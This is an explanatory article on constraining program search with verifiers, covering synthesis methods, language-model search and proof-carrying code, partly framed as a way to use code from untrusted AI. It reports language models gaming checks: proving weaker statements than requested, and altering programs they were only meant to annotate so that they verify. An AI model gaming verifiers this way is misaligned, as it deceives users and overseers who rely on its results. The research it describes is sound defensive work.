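# Verifier-based constraints on program search

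## What does it mean to constrain a program search with a verifier?

A verifier-based constraint on program search allows the search to return only a program that a separate checking procedure, the *verifier*, has accepted. A *program search* is any automatic process that proposes programs and returns one of them. Some searches run through all short programs in order of length, some mutate and recombine programs in imitation of natural selection, and a language model that writes code on request also counts. A *candidate* is a program that the search has proposed but the verifier has not yet checked. The verifier checks each candidate against a *specification*, a precise statement in a formal language of what the program must or must not do.

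The idea comes from program synthesis, the field of computer science concerned with deriving programs automatically from a description of the result. Synthesis began as theorem proving, in which the computer proved that every input has a correct output and extracted the program from the proof. Such tools turned out to be hard to build at scale, as Rajeev Alur, Rishabh Singh, Dana Fisman and Armando Solar-Lezama recount in *Search-based Program Synthesis* (2018), and an alternative developed in which one component searches through candidate programs and another checks them. Besides speed, this approach has the advantage that the searching component can be erratic, opaque or even hostile, so long as the checking component is right. Some AI safety researchers are therefore interested in it as a possible way to use code from a system that nobody trusts.

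### A running example

A very small task will serve throughout. A program receives two natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), x and y, and returns the larger. The specification is that the result is at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them. With f(x, y) for the result, *Proving Unrealizability for Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (2019) writes the same three clauses as a formula:

f(x, y) ≥ x ∧ f(x, y) ≥ y ∧ (f(x, y) = x ∨ f(x, y) = y)

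Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and the formula must hold for every x and y. The program "if x ≤ y then y else x" satisfies it. The formula gives no hint of a method, such as comparing the two numbers. *Results and Analysis of SyGuS-Comp'15* (2016), the report on a contest between synthesis tools, gives the task in machine-readable form, with one line for each clause.

The contest is named after syntax-guided synthesis, a general formulation of the problem that Alur, Bodik and colleagues define in *Syntax-Guided Synthesis*. The user supplies a background theory (such as integer arithmetic), the name and type of an unknown function f, a formula φ that constrains what f does, and a set L of expressions that constrains how f is written. The task is to find an expression e in L such that φ is true for all values of its variables when e replaces f.

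### Tests and proofs

Suppose that a search for a program that returns the larger of two numbers proposes x + y. On the inputs (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0), the candidate correctly returns 1, 1 and 0. It is correct on infinitely many inputs, because it works whenever one number is zero and the other is not negative. But on (1, 1) it returns 2 instead of 1. Testing a program shows only whether it is correct on the inputs tested.

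A proof instead works from the text of the program, such as "if x ≤ y then y else x". If x ≤ y, the program returns y, which is at least x by assumption, at least y trivially, and equal to y. If x > y, it returns x, and the same three facts hold with x and y swapped. These two cases cover every pair of numbers, so the proof shows that the program meets the specification on all of them without running it. Proofs about programs with loops usually need mathematical induction as well.

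A *proof checker* is a verifier that receives a finished proof and only confirms that each step follows the rules of a logic, which is routine work even though finding the proof may take great ingenuity. Other verifiers do the reasoning themselves. *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020) describes a method in which the verifier uses an automatic solver to determine whether any input would make the specification false. If the solver proves that there is none, the candidate is correct for all inputs. If there is one, the solver returns it as a counterexample, as it might return (1, 1) for x + y.

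The classic argument for preferring proof to testing is that there are too many possible inputs to test. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. It has 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence", and that a convincing demonstration of correctness has to take the mechanism's internal structure into account. He also wanted near-certainty about each part of a program, because if each of N parts is correct with probability p, the whole is correct with a probability of roughly pᴺ. At 99% per part, a program of 500 parts has less than a 1% chance of being correct.

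The slogan is slightly too strong. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that testing every input can prove a function correct if it has finitely many inputs. If x and y ranged only from 0 to 15, 256 runs would be enough. For a pair of 32-bit numbers, this would take more than 580 years at a billion runs a second, and for natural numbers it would never finish.

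### Soundness, completeness and the accepted set

A verifier is *sound* if it never accepts a program that violates the specification, and *complete* if it never rejects a program that meets it. In Communications of the ACM, Bertrand Meyer sorts verdicts into four groups: good programs accepted, violations caught, violations missed (which soundness rules out), and false alarms (which completeness rules out).

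Soundness or completeness alone is trivial to achieve. A verifier that rejects every program is perfectly sound, and one that accepts every program is perfectly complete. Leroy makes the same observation about compilers, which translate source code into machine code, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*. A compiler that fails on every input satisfies his definition of a verified compiler but is useless. Less extreme cases are common. For example, a verifier that accepts only the exact text "if x ≤ y then y else x" is sound for the running example but rejects "if x > y then x else y", which is just as correct. For rich specifications, logic makes some incompleteness unavoidable.

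Meyer's practical advice is to put soundness first, because a missed error does more damage than a false alarm, but he adds that programmers soon abandon a tool that raises too many false alarms. False alarms seem to matter less in a program search, where the machine just has to make another attempt. They become serious only when the verifier rejects so many programs that the search finds nothing it can return.

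The *accepted set* is the set of all programs that would pass a given verifier with a given specification. If the verifier is sound, every program in this set meets the specification; if it is also complete, the set contains every program that does. The search returns a member of the set or reports failure. The specification leaves open which member the search returns, and this *remaining freedom* can be very large.

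### A hard constraint and a score

Many program searches score each candidate and look for a high score. The candidate x + y passes three of the four tests above, so it scores 75%, and a search that has found nothing better will return it. Under a hard constraint, the same search returns nothing, because it rejects any candidate that fails a check, whatever its other merits.

The difference matters most when the incorrect program is more attractive. *Search-based Program Synthesis* gives the example of averaging two 32-bit integers. The obvious program, (x + y)/2, is wrong because the sum may be too large for 32 bits. A correct version first widens both numbers to 64 bits, but it is longer and may be slower. If the score rewards brevity and counts correct answers on a sample of small numbers, the wrong program scores higher.

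A search constrained by a verifier can still use scores. Alur, Bodik and colleagues note that several expressions may be correct, and suggest scoring each one, for example by its length, and asking for the correct expression with the lowest score. The score only ranks expressions that the verifier accepts, so a rejected expression stays rejected however well it scores.

### Three kinds of requirement

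A requirement can take the form of *a proof for each program*. Every candidate arrives with its own proof that it meets the specification, and a proof checker confirms the proof before anyone runs the program. Code delivered in this way is *proof-carrying code*. In the running example, the two-case argument would travel with the program. The receiver need not trust whoever or whatever wrote the code, because, as Leroy puts it, only the checker on the receiver's side needs trust. (What else has to be correct for the checker's verdict to mean anything is a large subject of its own.)

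The work of proof can also happen once, in advance, for *a verifier that then runs on every candidate*. Somebody establishes a single general statement about the verifier V:

for every program p, if V(p) = true, then p meets the specification

Once the verifier has been proved correct, the candidates need no proofs of their own. Leroy describes an unverified compiler whose output goes to a verified validator, which compares it with the source program. If the validator returns "true", the system releases the output; otherwise it reports an error. The combination is fully a verified compiler, even though its largest part may contain many mistakes. The argument doesn't depend on the unverified part being a compiler, so it applies to any kind of program search. The approach is worthwhile when the validator is smaller and simpler than the unverified part.

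Finally, *source-code properties* are requirements on how a program is written, such as its types, its length and the operations it may use. Suppose a candidate may contain only x, y, comparisons and "if ... then ... else". Then it can only return x or y, because each branch ends in one of them, however deeply the conditionals nest. This restriction guarantees the third clause of the specification for every such program, without a separate proof for each one. It does not guarantee the other two clauses, since the program "x" obeys the restriction but is wrong whenever y is larger.

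What we can infer about a program's behaviour from a property of its source code thus depends on whether someone has proved a theorem connecting the two. Type systems sort the values in a program into kinds and restrict how they may combine, and for some type systems there is a proof that a well-typed program cannot commit memory violations. No comparable theorem connects a limit on a program's length to what the program will do.

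### Where a requirement can act

A requirement can restrict *the language* of the programs being searched, making certain programs impossible to express. Alur, Bodik and colleagues give the example of matrix multiplication, where a language that allows only seven recursive multiplications forces the search to discover Strassen's algorithm. A language can also be too restrictive. Suppose it allows only linear expressions of the form ax + by + c. To match the maximum of x and y at (0, 0), c must be 0; at (1, 0), a must be 1; and at (0, 1), b must be 1. That leaves x + y, which is wrong at (1, 1), so no program in this language meets the specification.

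Checking each partial program can save a great deal of work. Suppose the search has written "if x ≤ y then x else" but not the rest. On the input (0, 1), every completion will return 0, which is less than y. The verifier can therefore discard all of the infinitely many completions at once.

The simplest arrangement, and the one that provides the guarantee, is to run the verifier on each *finished* candidate. If the verifier is sound and the search returns only programs that pass, every returned program meets the specification, regardless of how the search found it.

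When the search is done by a language model, developers can also use the verdict as *a training reward*, so that the model writes passing programs more often. This turns the constraint back into a score, because training makes violating programs less likely but not impossible. A developer who wants the guarantee still has to run the verifier on the finished candidate.

### Violations, and behaviour that the specification permits

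*Unwanted behaviour* is behaviour that the people running the search would reject, whether or not the specification forbids it. Under the three-clause specification, x + y is both unwanted and a violation, so a sound verifier will never accept it. If the third clause is dropped, the result need only be at least x and at least y, and x + y satisfies both conditions for all natural numbers. A sound verifier can then accept x + y, and a proof that it meets the specification can be valid. The program is still unwanted because it returns 2 when x and y are both 1, and the person running the search wanted the larger of the two numbers.

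Such gaps can be hard to see. Alur, Bodik and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a specification for integers that requires f(x, y) = f(y, x) and f(x, y) ≥ x, and they give the maximum as a solution. The sum x + y fails this specification because adding a negative y makes the result smaller than x, but it satisfies the same formula over the natural numbers.

The full three-clause specification fixes the result for every input, but it doesn't constrain anything else a program might do. A program could take a year to answer, or send both numbers to a stranger before returning the larger, and still meet all three clauses. Sending the numbers away takes only a few lines in an ordinary programming language, though it is impossible in a language of pure arithmetic.

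Soundness is always relative to a specification. Meyer makes the related point that, in program analysis generally, the decision about what counts as a violation is "human and subjective" and comes before any question of whether the tool is sound. A sound verifier stops any search, even a malicious one, from returning a program that violates the specification. If the specification permits some unwanted behaviour, whether the returned program has that behaviour depends on which programs the verifier accepts and how the search chooses among them.

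That choice can go wrong without any ill intent. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) describes a common method that tries candidates in order of increasing size and so tends to return the simplest one that works. Given the two-clause specification and a language with addition, such a search tries x + y before the longer conditional and stops there, returning a program that passes the verifier but doesn't do what was requested. A language model given the English request as well would probably have written the conditional, because the request contains information that the specification omits.

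## How does a search find programs that a verifier accepts?

The simplest method, *generate-and-test*, proposes a candidate, runs the verifier on it, and repeats until one passes. If the search lists programs in order of size and every check finishes, it will eventually reach any program that passes, but it may have to check many others first. With only 0, 1, x, y and addition, there are 4 expressions with one symbol, 16 that add two symbols, 128 that add three, and more than 5 billion that add ten. *Search-based Program Synthesis* notes that the number of programs grows exponentially with their size, so even a much faster computer only lets the search reach slightly longer programs.

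Checking a candidate on all inputs also takes far more computation than running it on one. Practical methods are therefore designed to generate fewer candidates or to reject most of them without a full check.

### Counterexample-guided synthesis

*Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*, or CEGIS, keeps a list of inputs on which earlier candidates failed. The search looks for a candidate that meets the specification on those inputs, which it can test by running the candidate on each one. The verifier then checks the candidate on all possible inputs. If the check fails, the verifier returns a counterexample, which CEGIS adds to the list before searching again. Lecture slides from the University of Washington credit the method to a 2006 paper by Solar-Lezama and colleagues.

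For the task of returning the larger of x and y, the list starts empty, so the search may propose anything. *Search-based Program Synthesis* works through this task in a language that also contains the constants 0 and 1. A run might go as follows:

| Round | Candidate | Counterexample | Candidate's result | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | y | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
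| 3 | 1 | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | x + y | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | if x ≤ y then y else x | none | | |

The search proposes the constant 1 in round 3 because 1 is the right answer for both inputs listed so far. If the language had no constants, the search could go straight to x + y, which also fits both. By round 5 the list contains four inputs, and the shortest expression that fits them all is the correct one, so the search needs only five runs of the verifier.

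The search never proposes a rejected candidate again, because that candidate fails on an input that is now on the list. If the search proposes candidates in order of size and a correct program exists, the search will reach it, because only finitely many candidates come before it. If no correct program exists in an infinite language, the search may run forever. It can stop if no expression in the language fits the listed inputs, because then none can meet the full specification.

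The search also uses the list of inputs to avoid duplicates. Suppose the task is to return a number larger than both x and y, and the only listed input is (0, 1). On this input, 0 gives the same result as x, and 1 gives the same result as y, so the search discards both constants. It builds longer expressions from x and y alone, discards x + x, x + y and y + x as duplicates, and reaches y + y, which returns 2 and passes. The verifier then finds that y + y fails on (1, 0). Because x and 0 differ on this input, the search has to rebuild its list of expressions from the start. Discarding duplicates greatly reduces the number of expressions to check in practice, but that number still grows exponentially with their depth.

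### Shrinking the space with a grammar

In syntax-guided synthesis, the user describes the set of allowed expressions with a grammar, which is a set of rules for building them.

Suppose the grammar for the running example allows only x, y, tests with ≤ between the two variables, and "if ... then ... else". There are 2 candidates without a conditional and 16 with exactly one, since there are four possible tests and two choices for each branch. Two of these 18 candidates are correct. The grammar excludes x + y and the constant 1, so CEGIS needs only three rounds. The candidate x fails in the first round, y fails in the second, and every one-conditional program that fits both counterexamples is correct. The same grammar cannot express a program that returns a number larger than both x and y, because its programs can only return x or y.

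A grammar can also exclude operations that the user wants to avoid. *Search-based Program Synthesis* asks whether a program can average two 32-bit integers without widening them to 64 bits. The grammar omits the widening operations and allows addition, shifts and operations on individual bits. One solution is

(x & y) + ((x ^ y) >> 1)

Here & keeps the bits set in both x and y, ^ keeps the bits set in only one of them, and >> 1 halves a number by shifting its bits right one place. The formula works because x + y equals 2(x & y) + (x ^ y). Every intermediate result fits into 32 bits, so nothing overflows. Few programmers would think of this expression, but a solver can check that it agrees with the widened version on every pair of inputs.

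A third use is enforcing properties that a specification of inputs and outputs leaves out. An attacker can sometimes learn a secret key by timing an encryption circuit, even if every output is correct. One defence is to give all paths from input to output the same number of gates. *Search-based Program Synthesis* reports that Eldib and colleagues wrote a grammar that produces only circuits of this form, then used a solver to find one equivalent to an existing circuit. The solver's circuit was smaller than one other researchers had made by hand.

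Solvers also improved by assembling programs from parts. EUSolver, which won the general track of the 2017 synthesis competition, looks for short expressions that are each correct on some of the listed inputs. In the running example, x is correct on some inputs and y on the others. The solver then finds a test that separates the two groups, x ≤ y, and uses it to join the two expressions, without enumerating every expression shorter than the combined program. At the first competition in 2014, every solver could find the maximum of two numbers, one could manage three, and none could manage four. By 2017 solvers could handle 21 numbers, although that took 2,100 seconds and produced an expression of size 1,621. Solvers did best with a restricted grammar, a single unknown function and a specification that fully determined the function's result, conditions that few ordinary programming tasks meet.

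### Searching for the proof as well

The candidates so far contain no loops, and automatic solvers can often check such programs unaided. Checking a loop usually requires a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true every time execution reaches the top of the loop. Suppose a program sets i to m and j to n, where m is at least 0, then subtracts 1 from i and adds 1 to j while i is positive. The program should end with j equal to m + n. A suitable invariant is "i + j = m + n and i ≥ 0". It is true at the start, and each pass preserves it. When the loop stops, i is 0, so j is m + n.

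Without such an invariant, the verifier may reject a correct program because it cannot find a proof. A search can look for the invariant as it does for a program, using the three conditions just given as the specification.

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, took the search for proofs to its logical extreme. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) sums up the main idea as searching the space of all proofs instead of the space of all programs. The user supplies a specification, for example a slow program p\* that gives correct answers. To compute the answer for an input x, Hutter's algorithm runs three processes in parallel:

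- Process A gets 10% of the computing time and lists all the proofs in a formal logic, one after another. When a proof shows that some program p always agrees with p\* and never takes longer than a stated time bound, process A adds p and its bound to a list.
- Process B gets another 10%. It calculates the listed time bounds for the input x and keeps track of the program with the lowest one.
- Process C gets the remaining 80% and runs the program with the lowest bound so far. It allows one step, then two, then four, and so on, and picks the best program afresh each time. When a program finishes, process C prints the answer and stops everything.

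Process C runs only p\* itself or programs with a proof that they agree with it, so the answer is correct. Hutter proves that, for every program p with a suitable proof, the total time satisfies

time(x) ≤ 5 · t(x) + d · time_t(x) + c

where t(x) is the proven time bound for p, time_t(x) is the time needed to calculate that bound, and d and c are constants that depend on p but not on x. The factor of 5 comes from the doubling allowances. If p needs at most t steps, some allowance between t and 2t is enough to finish it. All the allowances up to that point add up to less than 4t steps, and because process C has only 80% of the time, these take at most 5t.

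Hutter illustrates the theorem with multiplying two n × n matrices. The standard method takes about 2n³ operations, and nobody knows whether n² log n is possible. If a program that fast exists and has a proof, then for large enough n Hutter's algorithm is at most about five times slower, even if nobody has found that program.

An older method, Levin search, runs all programs at once and gives a program of length l a share 2⁻ˡ of the time. It checks each answer as it appears, so it works only if answers are easy to check, and the factor of 2ˡ multiplies the whole running time. Hutter's algorithm checks a program once for all inputs, which moves most of the search time into the constant c.

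That constant makes Hutter's algorithm unusable. According to Hutter, c is 40 · 2ˡ⁺¹ times a term that grows with l², where l is now the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, the equivalent of 125 characters of text, 40 · 2¹⁰⁰¹ alone is more than 10³⁰² steps. Hutter calls his bounds for the constants "tremendous". Gödel machines, hypothetical programs that rewrite their own code once they have proved that the change is an improvement, rely on a similar search. Hutter's result shows that proof requirements needn't make programs slow in the long run, but any usable search needs a much better way of guessing.

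### Random search for fast code

The survey *Program Synthesis* lists random search as one of the field's main techniques, alongside enumeration, constraint solving and deduction from examples. Random search suits problems where a correct program already exists and the goal is to find a faster one.

Cryptographic code is a good case because it runs constantly and a single error can compromise security. *CRYPTONITE* (2025) describes Fiat Cryptography as a library of verified and automatically generated routines for elliptic-curve cryptography. Joel Kuepper, Andres Erbsen, Jason Gross and colleagues built on it in *CryptOpt* (2023). Their system makes random changes to an assembly program, such as reordering its operations, times the result on the actual processor, and keeps changes that make the program faster. An equivalence checker, itself formally proven correct, then compares the assembly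 code with the original routine. Kuepper and colleagues report that the resulting code is significantly faster than what the compilers GCC and Clang produce.

Timing on real hardware is noisy, and a processor's behaviour is hard to model. Neither affects the guarantee, because a misleading measurement can at worst make the search keep a slower program. The checker's task is easier than verification in general because these routines have no loops or branches, and the checker has an existing program to compare the candidate with.

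### Language models with a verifier inside the search

A language model trained on code mostly guesses plausible programs, so a search that uses one can reach programs far too long to find by enumeration. The model can also write the loop invariants and other proof steps that a verifier needs. The easiest way to combine the model with a verifier is to sample complete programs until one passes, which is generate-and-test with better guesses. However, an error near the beginning of a program wastes the work of generating the rest.

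In *VerMCTS*, Brandfonbrener, Henniger and colleagues (2024) had the verifier check programs while the model was still writing them. They used Dafny, a programming language whose verifier does much of the reasoning automatically, and Coq, a proof assistant that requires more of the proof to be written out. Their method adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to explore a tree of possible moves, returning most often to the promising branches. Here, each node is a partial program, and each branch continues it in a different way.

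At every step the algorithm picks a node in the tree and has the model extend that node's program until the verifier can accept or reject it. If the verifier finds an error, the algorithm discards the continuation and records a value of −1. Otherwise it adds the longer program to the tree with a value of +1. For example, the verifier can't yet accept or reject the fragment "datatype Expr =" because the definition is incomplete, so the model keeps writing. Once the model adds a first case, the fragment passes.

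The algorithm chooses the node with the highest score:

score = p · C · √(log N_parent / N) + average value so far

N is the number of visits to the node, N_parent is the number of visits to its parent, and C controls how strongly the search favours rarely visited nodes. Every node also has a "widen" child. When the algorithm selects it, the model writes an alternative continuation from the same point. The weight p is 1 for ordinary nodes and 0.1 for widen nodes, so the search tends to go deep first and try alternatives later.

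A value of +1 means only that the verifier has found no error yet, and a definition it accepts may still make the final proof impossible. A value of −1 is conclusive because no continuation can repair the error. How much work the search saves also depends on how early the verifier can return a value. Dafny checks whole functions, so in one of the paper's examples it detected an illegal clause near the top of a function only after the model had finished the function.

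Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested the method on 15 problems, 9 in Dafny and 6 in Coq. One problem was to define a binary search tree and an insertion function, and to prove that insertion keeps the tree in order. With a budget of 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model produces), the method's average success rate was about 30 percentage points higher than that of repeatedly sampling whole programs. This was a fourfold improvement on Dafny, while whole-program sampling never succeeded on Coq within the budget. A conventional tree search, which ran the verifier only on complete programs, came second. Showing the model the verifier's error messages after failed attempts did worst. Four problems, one in Dafny and three in Coq, were not solved by any method.

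The base model had 34 billion parameters and was from 2023, so the comparison between search methods is now more informative than the success rates. Hints in the prompts also contributed to the Coq results. For one problem, the hints spelled out most of the proof.

The model writes both the program and the statements to be proved, so it could pass the verifier by proving something easier than the user requested. The researchers therefore added a second statement, hidden from the model, that the verifier can prove only if the model's own statement is strong enough. This check has to be complete to prevent this, but for one property of the list-reversal problem, the version printed in the paper's appendix is an empty placeholder marked "TODO".

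### Programs that call a language model

All these methods produce ordinary code. Many recent programs, however, call a language model while they run, and nobody can prove in advance what a large model will output. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) handles this by proving the rest of the program correct and checking the model's output each time.

Every model call has a *contract*, a small specification for that call's output. The model produces an output, and a checker tests it against the contract. If the output fails, the program sends the model the conditions that were violated and tries again, up to five times in the experiments. If all attempts fail, the program uses a *fallback*, ordinary code proven to satisfy the contract, so the call always returns an acceptable output.

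In the running example, the checker would test a proposed number against the three clauses. The fallback would be "if x ≤ y then y else x", which already solves the task, so the model would serve no purpose. The arrangement is useful when the contract is easy to satisfy but the task is hard to do well. In one of the paper's tasks, a model must add loop invariants and similar annotations to a Dafny program so that the program verifies. The contract requires the output to be readable Dafny code that differs from the input only in its annotations. The fallback returns the input unchanged, which satisfies the contract but usually does not solve the task.

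A second language model, the planner, writes the whole program in Dafny, including the contracts and fallbacks. Dafny's verifier first checks the fallbacks. It then checks that the program meets the user's specification, relying only on the contracts and assuming nothing about the model behind them. If the check fails, the planner receives the error and tries again, much as in CEGIS. The proof holds for any values of the model's parameters, so developers can keep training the model without repeating the proof.

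The soundness theorem covers every program that the system returns and every valid input, assuming that the user describes the library functions correctly and that these functions always terminate and have no side effects. The experiments ran a Python translation of the verified Dafny code, so the translator must also be correct.

The table gives the percentage of test cases solved, with the percentage that violated the specification in brackets. HumanEvalDafny and DafnyBench are collections of problems for the annotation task. The airline and retail tests simulate customer service, where the specification is company policy, such as refund rules. GSM-Symbolic consists of school word problems to be answered with mathematical expressions. The last column shows how often the fallback produced the final output.

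| Test | Model alone | Strongest rival | SEVerA | Fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | 73.7 (8.1) | 86.9 (4.0) | 97.0 (0) | 5.1 |
| DafnyBench | 68.7 (10.3) | 81.6 (8.2) | 89.1 (0) | 7.9 |
| Retail | 11.3 (76.3) | 42.2 (0) | 53.6 (0) | 15.6 |
| Airline | 13.2 (68.4) | 39.4 (0) | 52.6 (0) | 21.6 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 38.3 (10.6) | 44.7 (2.1) | 66.0 (0) | 2.1 |

The theorem guarantees the zeros as long as its assumptions hold, so the higher success rates are the more surprising result. Without the constraints, the same search solved 84.8% of HumanEvalDafny and 44.7% of the airline cases, and it violated the airline policy in 25.5% of the airline cases. Banerjee and colleagues explain that the constraints block shortcuts, so the search has to find real solutions. On HumanEvalDafny, for example, the model alone got 76.8% of programs to verify, but only 73.7% verified with the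 original program intact. In the rest, the model had changed the program it was supposed to annotate.

Some of the test sets are small. The airline test has 38 conversations after training cases and examples are removed, so 52.6% against 39.4% means 20 successes against 15. Feedback about broken conditions seems to matter. Without it, success on HumanEvalDafny fell from 97.0% to 88.8%, and the program used the fallback almost twice as often.

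A fourth task was to recover a mathematical formula from noisy data while respecting known bounds on its values. The system found a verified program in 33 of 35 cases and returned nothing in the other two. PySR, a widely used evolutionary search for formulas, produced a formula that broke the bounds on the test data in 63% of cases.

In the customer-service tests, the guarantee covers each action the program takes, such as issuing a refund, but success means resolving the customer's request. Nearly half of the airline conversations ended without a resolution, although no action broke the policy. The specifications also don't limit running time or the number of model calls, which Banerjee and colleagues leave to future work.

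## How does proof-carrying code work?

The methods above assume that whoever runs the search also runs the verifier. Often, though, a program comes from somebody else, and the receiver wants to check it quickly without repeating the proof search. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, developed proof-carrying code for this situation in operating systems. Applications sometimes need to run a small piece of their own code inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one stray write can corrupt every other program's data. Existing systems protected the kernel by checking memory accesses while the code ran, which slowed the code down. Proof-carrying code instead comes with a proof that it makes no forbidden accesses.

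The procedure has four steps:

1. The receiver publishes a *safety policy*, a formal description of what the code may do.
2. A program called a *verification-condition generator* turns the code into a logical formula, the *verification condition*. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy.
3. The producer finds a proof of the formula and sends it with the code.
4. The receiver generates the formula again from the code that arrived, and checks that the proof proves it. If so, the receiver can run the code any number of times without further checks.

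### The safety policy

The policy consists of the generator, a set of axioms and proof rules, and a *precondition*, which states what the receiver promises about the machine when the code starts. It can also include a *postcondition*, which must be true when the code finishes.

To define safety, Necula and Lee describe an imaginary version of the processor they used, the DEC Alpha. The imaginary processor checks that the address is readable before each read from memory, and writable before each write. If a check fails, the machine gets stuck. A program is safe if this never happens. The real Alpha doesn't perform these checks, but a safe program behaves identically on both machines.

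A policy can be more detailed than a list of permitted addresses. In one example, a kernel table entry has a tag and a data word. The application's code may always read both, but it may write to the data word only if the tag is not zero. The sample program loads the data word and adds 1 before testing the tag, because this order suits the processor, and writes the result back only if the tag is not zero. The program can still be proved to follow the policy despite this unusual order, and checking the proof takes 1.4 milliseconds.

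### Proving that a read stays in bounds

The generator works backwards from the end of the program. For each instruction, it calculates what must be true beforehand for the rest of the program to be safe:

| Instruction | What must be true before it |
|---|---|
| return | the postcondition, if there is one |
| r5 := r1 + 8 | whatever must be true afterwards, with r1 + 8 in place of r5 |
| r4 := memory[r5] | readable(r5), and whatever must be true afterwards, with memory[r5] in place of r4 |
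| memory[r5] := r4 | writable(r5), and whatever must be true afterwards, with the memory updated |
| jump if r2 = 0 | if r2 = 0, the condition at the target of the jump; otherwise, the condition at the next instruction |

Suppose the code examines a network packet. Register r1 holds the packet's address and r2 its length in bytes. The kernel's precondition includes these two promises:

r2 ≥ 64

for every i, if 0 ≤ i < r2 and i is a multiple of 8, then readable(r1 + i)

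The first reflects the minimum length of an Ethernet packet. The second is about multiples of 8 because the Alpha reads 8 bytes at a time. Now take a program with three instructions:

1. r5 := r1 + 8
2. r4 := memory[r5]
3. return

There is no postcondition, so nothing needs to be true before the return. Before the read, readable(r5) must be true. Before the addition, this becomes readable(r1 + 8). The verification condition is therefore that, for all contents of the registers and memory, the precondition implies readable(r1 + 8).

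Setting i to 8 in the second promise proves that r1 + 8 is readable, because 8 is a multiple of 8, is not negative, and is less than r2, which is at least 64.

If the program read from r1 + 64 instead, the same argument would require 64 < r2. The precondition doesn't guarantee this because a packet may be exactly 64 bytes long, so the proof fails. The producer can fix the program by adding a test that skips the read when r2 ≤ 64. The verification condition then requires readable(r1 + 64) only if r2 > 64, which follows from the second promise.

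The proof guarantees safety only if the kernel meets the conditions the proof assumes. If the kernel passed the first program a 4-byte packet, the proof would still be valid, but the read could go out of bounds.

A program with loops also needs a loop invariant for each loop. The producer sends the invariants with the code. The receiver doesn't have to trust them, because the verification condition requires a proof that each one is an invariant.

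### Checking the proof

Necula and Lee write their proofs in the Edinburgh Logical Framework, a small typed language. Each formula corresponds to a type, and a proof of the formula is an expression of that type, so checking a proof only requires checking the type of an expression. Their checker is about five pages of C code, and they remark that a programmer who distrusts it can easily write another.

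The checker also works for other policies. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula used it to check a hand-written assembly routine that sums the numbers in a list from a program written in ML, a high-level language. The policy required the routine to respect the way the ML compiler lays out lists in memory. Necula replaced the rules about packets with rules about ML's types and left the checker unchanged.

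### The packet-filter experiment

A packet filter is a small program that examines each incoming network packet and decides whether an application should receive it. It runs inside the kernel so that the kernel doesn't have to wake the application for every packet. Necula and Lee wrote four filters in hand-optimised assembly language. Their policy allowed a filter to read only the packet and 16 bytes of scratch memory, and to write only to the scratch memory. All jumps had to go forwards, which rules out loops and so ensures that the filter finishes. The filter also had to leave certain registers unchanged.

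| Filter | Accepts | Instructions | Code and proof (bytes) | Checking time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| 2 | IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| 3 | IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| 4 | TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The sizes include a table used to decode the proof. The proofs themselves were about three times the size of the code. Checking needed at most 25 kilobytes of working memory.

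The researchers compared the speed of the filters with proofs against three alternatives, using 200,000 packets recorded from a busy university network. The standard method, the BSD Packet Filter, interpreted each filter and checked its memory accesses as it ran, which made it about ten times slower. Software fault isolation, which inserts extra instructions to keep memory accesses within a permitted region, came closest, but the filters with proofs were still about 25% faster. They were also about twice as fast as filters written in Modula-3, a language with built-in safety checks. The Modula-3 compiler could not remove most of its checks because programmers have no way to specify in the language that every packet is at least 64 bytes long, a fact included in the safety policy's precondition.

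Checking the proof delays the start, but only once. For filter 4, faster filtering had made up for the delay after 1,200 packets compared with the BSD Packet Filter, and after 28,000 compared with fault isolation. At the network's average of about 1,000 packets a second, that is roughly 1 second and 28 seconds, respectively.

The comparison is biased in favour of fault isolation, because the fault-isolated version let a filter read anywhere in a 2,048-byte block, even beyond the end of the packet. The tenfold advantage over interpretation, however, dates from 1996. eBPF, the BSD Packet Filter's successor in Linux, can compile filters to machine code after the kernel has analysed them.

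### Why the producer need not be trusted

Suppose an attacker intercepts the three-instruction program above and changes the 8 to 4,096. The receiver generates the formula from the altered code, so the formula requires readable(r1 + 4,096). The attached proof only establishes readable(r1 + 8), so the check fails. The attacker can't fix this by changing the proof too, because the precondition doesn't imply the new formula.

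If the attacker changes the 8 to 16 and supplies a new proof, the check succeeds, but the program is still safe because byte 16 is also inside the packet. Any change to the code or the proof either fails the check or leaves a program that obeys the policy.

This argument doesn't depend on who produced the code or how, so it also applies to a program search that proposes each candidate together with a proof. A digital signature, by contrast, only establishes where the code came from, and Necula and Lee point out that an unsafe program is as easy to sign as a safe one.

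They call any undetected change "harmless", which is true for the kernel but not necessarily for the application. An attacker could alter filter 2 to accept packets from a different network and attach a suitable proof, and the kernel would accept it. The kernel would also accept a filter that rejects every packet, because the policy covers memory, registers and jumps, but not which packets the filter should select.

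### The cost of finding proofs

Necula and Lee describe their theorem prover as "admittedly a toy". It took 5 to 10 seconds to prove a packet filter safe, and when it failed to find a proof, the programmer had to add another fact about arithmetic, such as that r1 > 0 implies r1 ≥ 0. Necula concedes that they chose the axioms "a bit haphazardly", adding more as needed. This is a weakness because the receiver has to accept every axiom a proof uses, and a false one could let an unsafe program through.

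Loops were a bigger obstacle. For a 39-instruction checksum routine, the researchers had to write the loop invariant by hand. The routine ran twice as fast as the kernel's C version, and its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check. Proofs can also grow exponentially with program length, especially when a program has many tests in a row, although this did not happen in the examples they tried.

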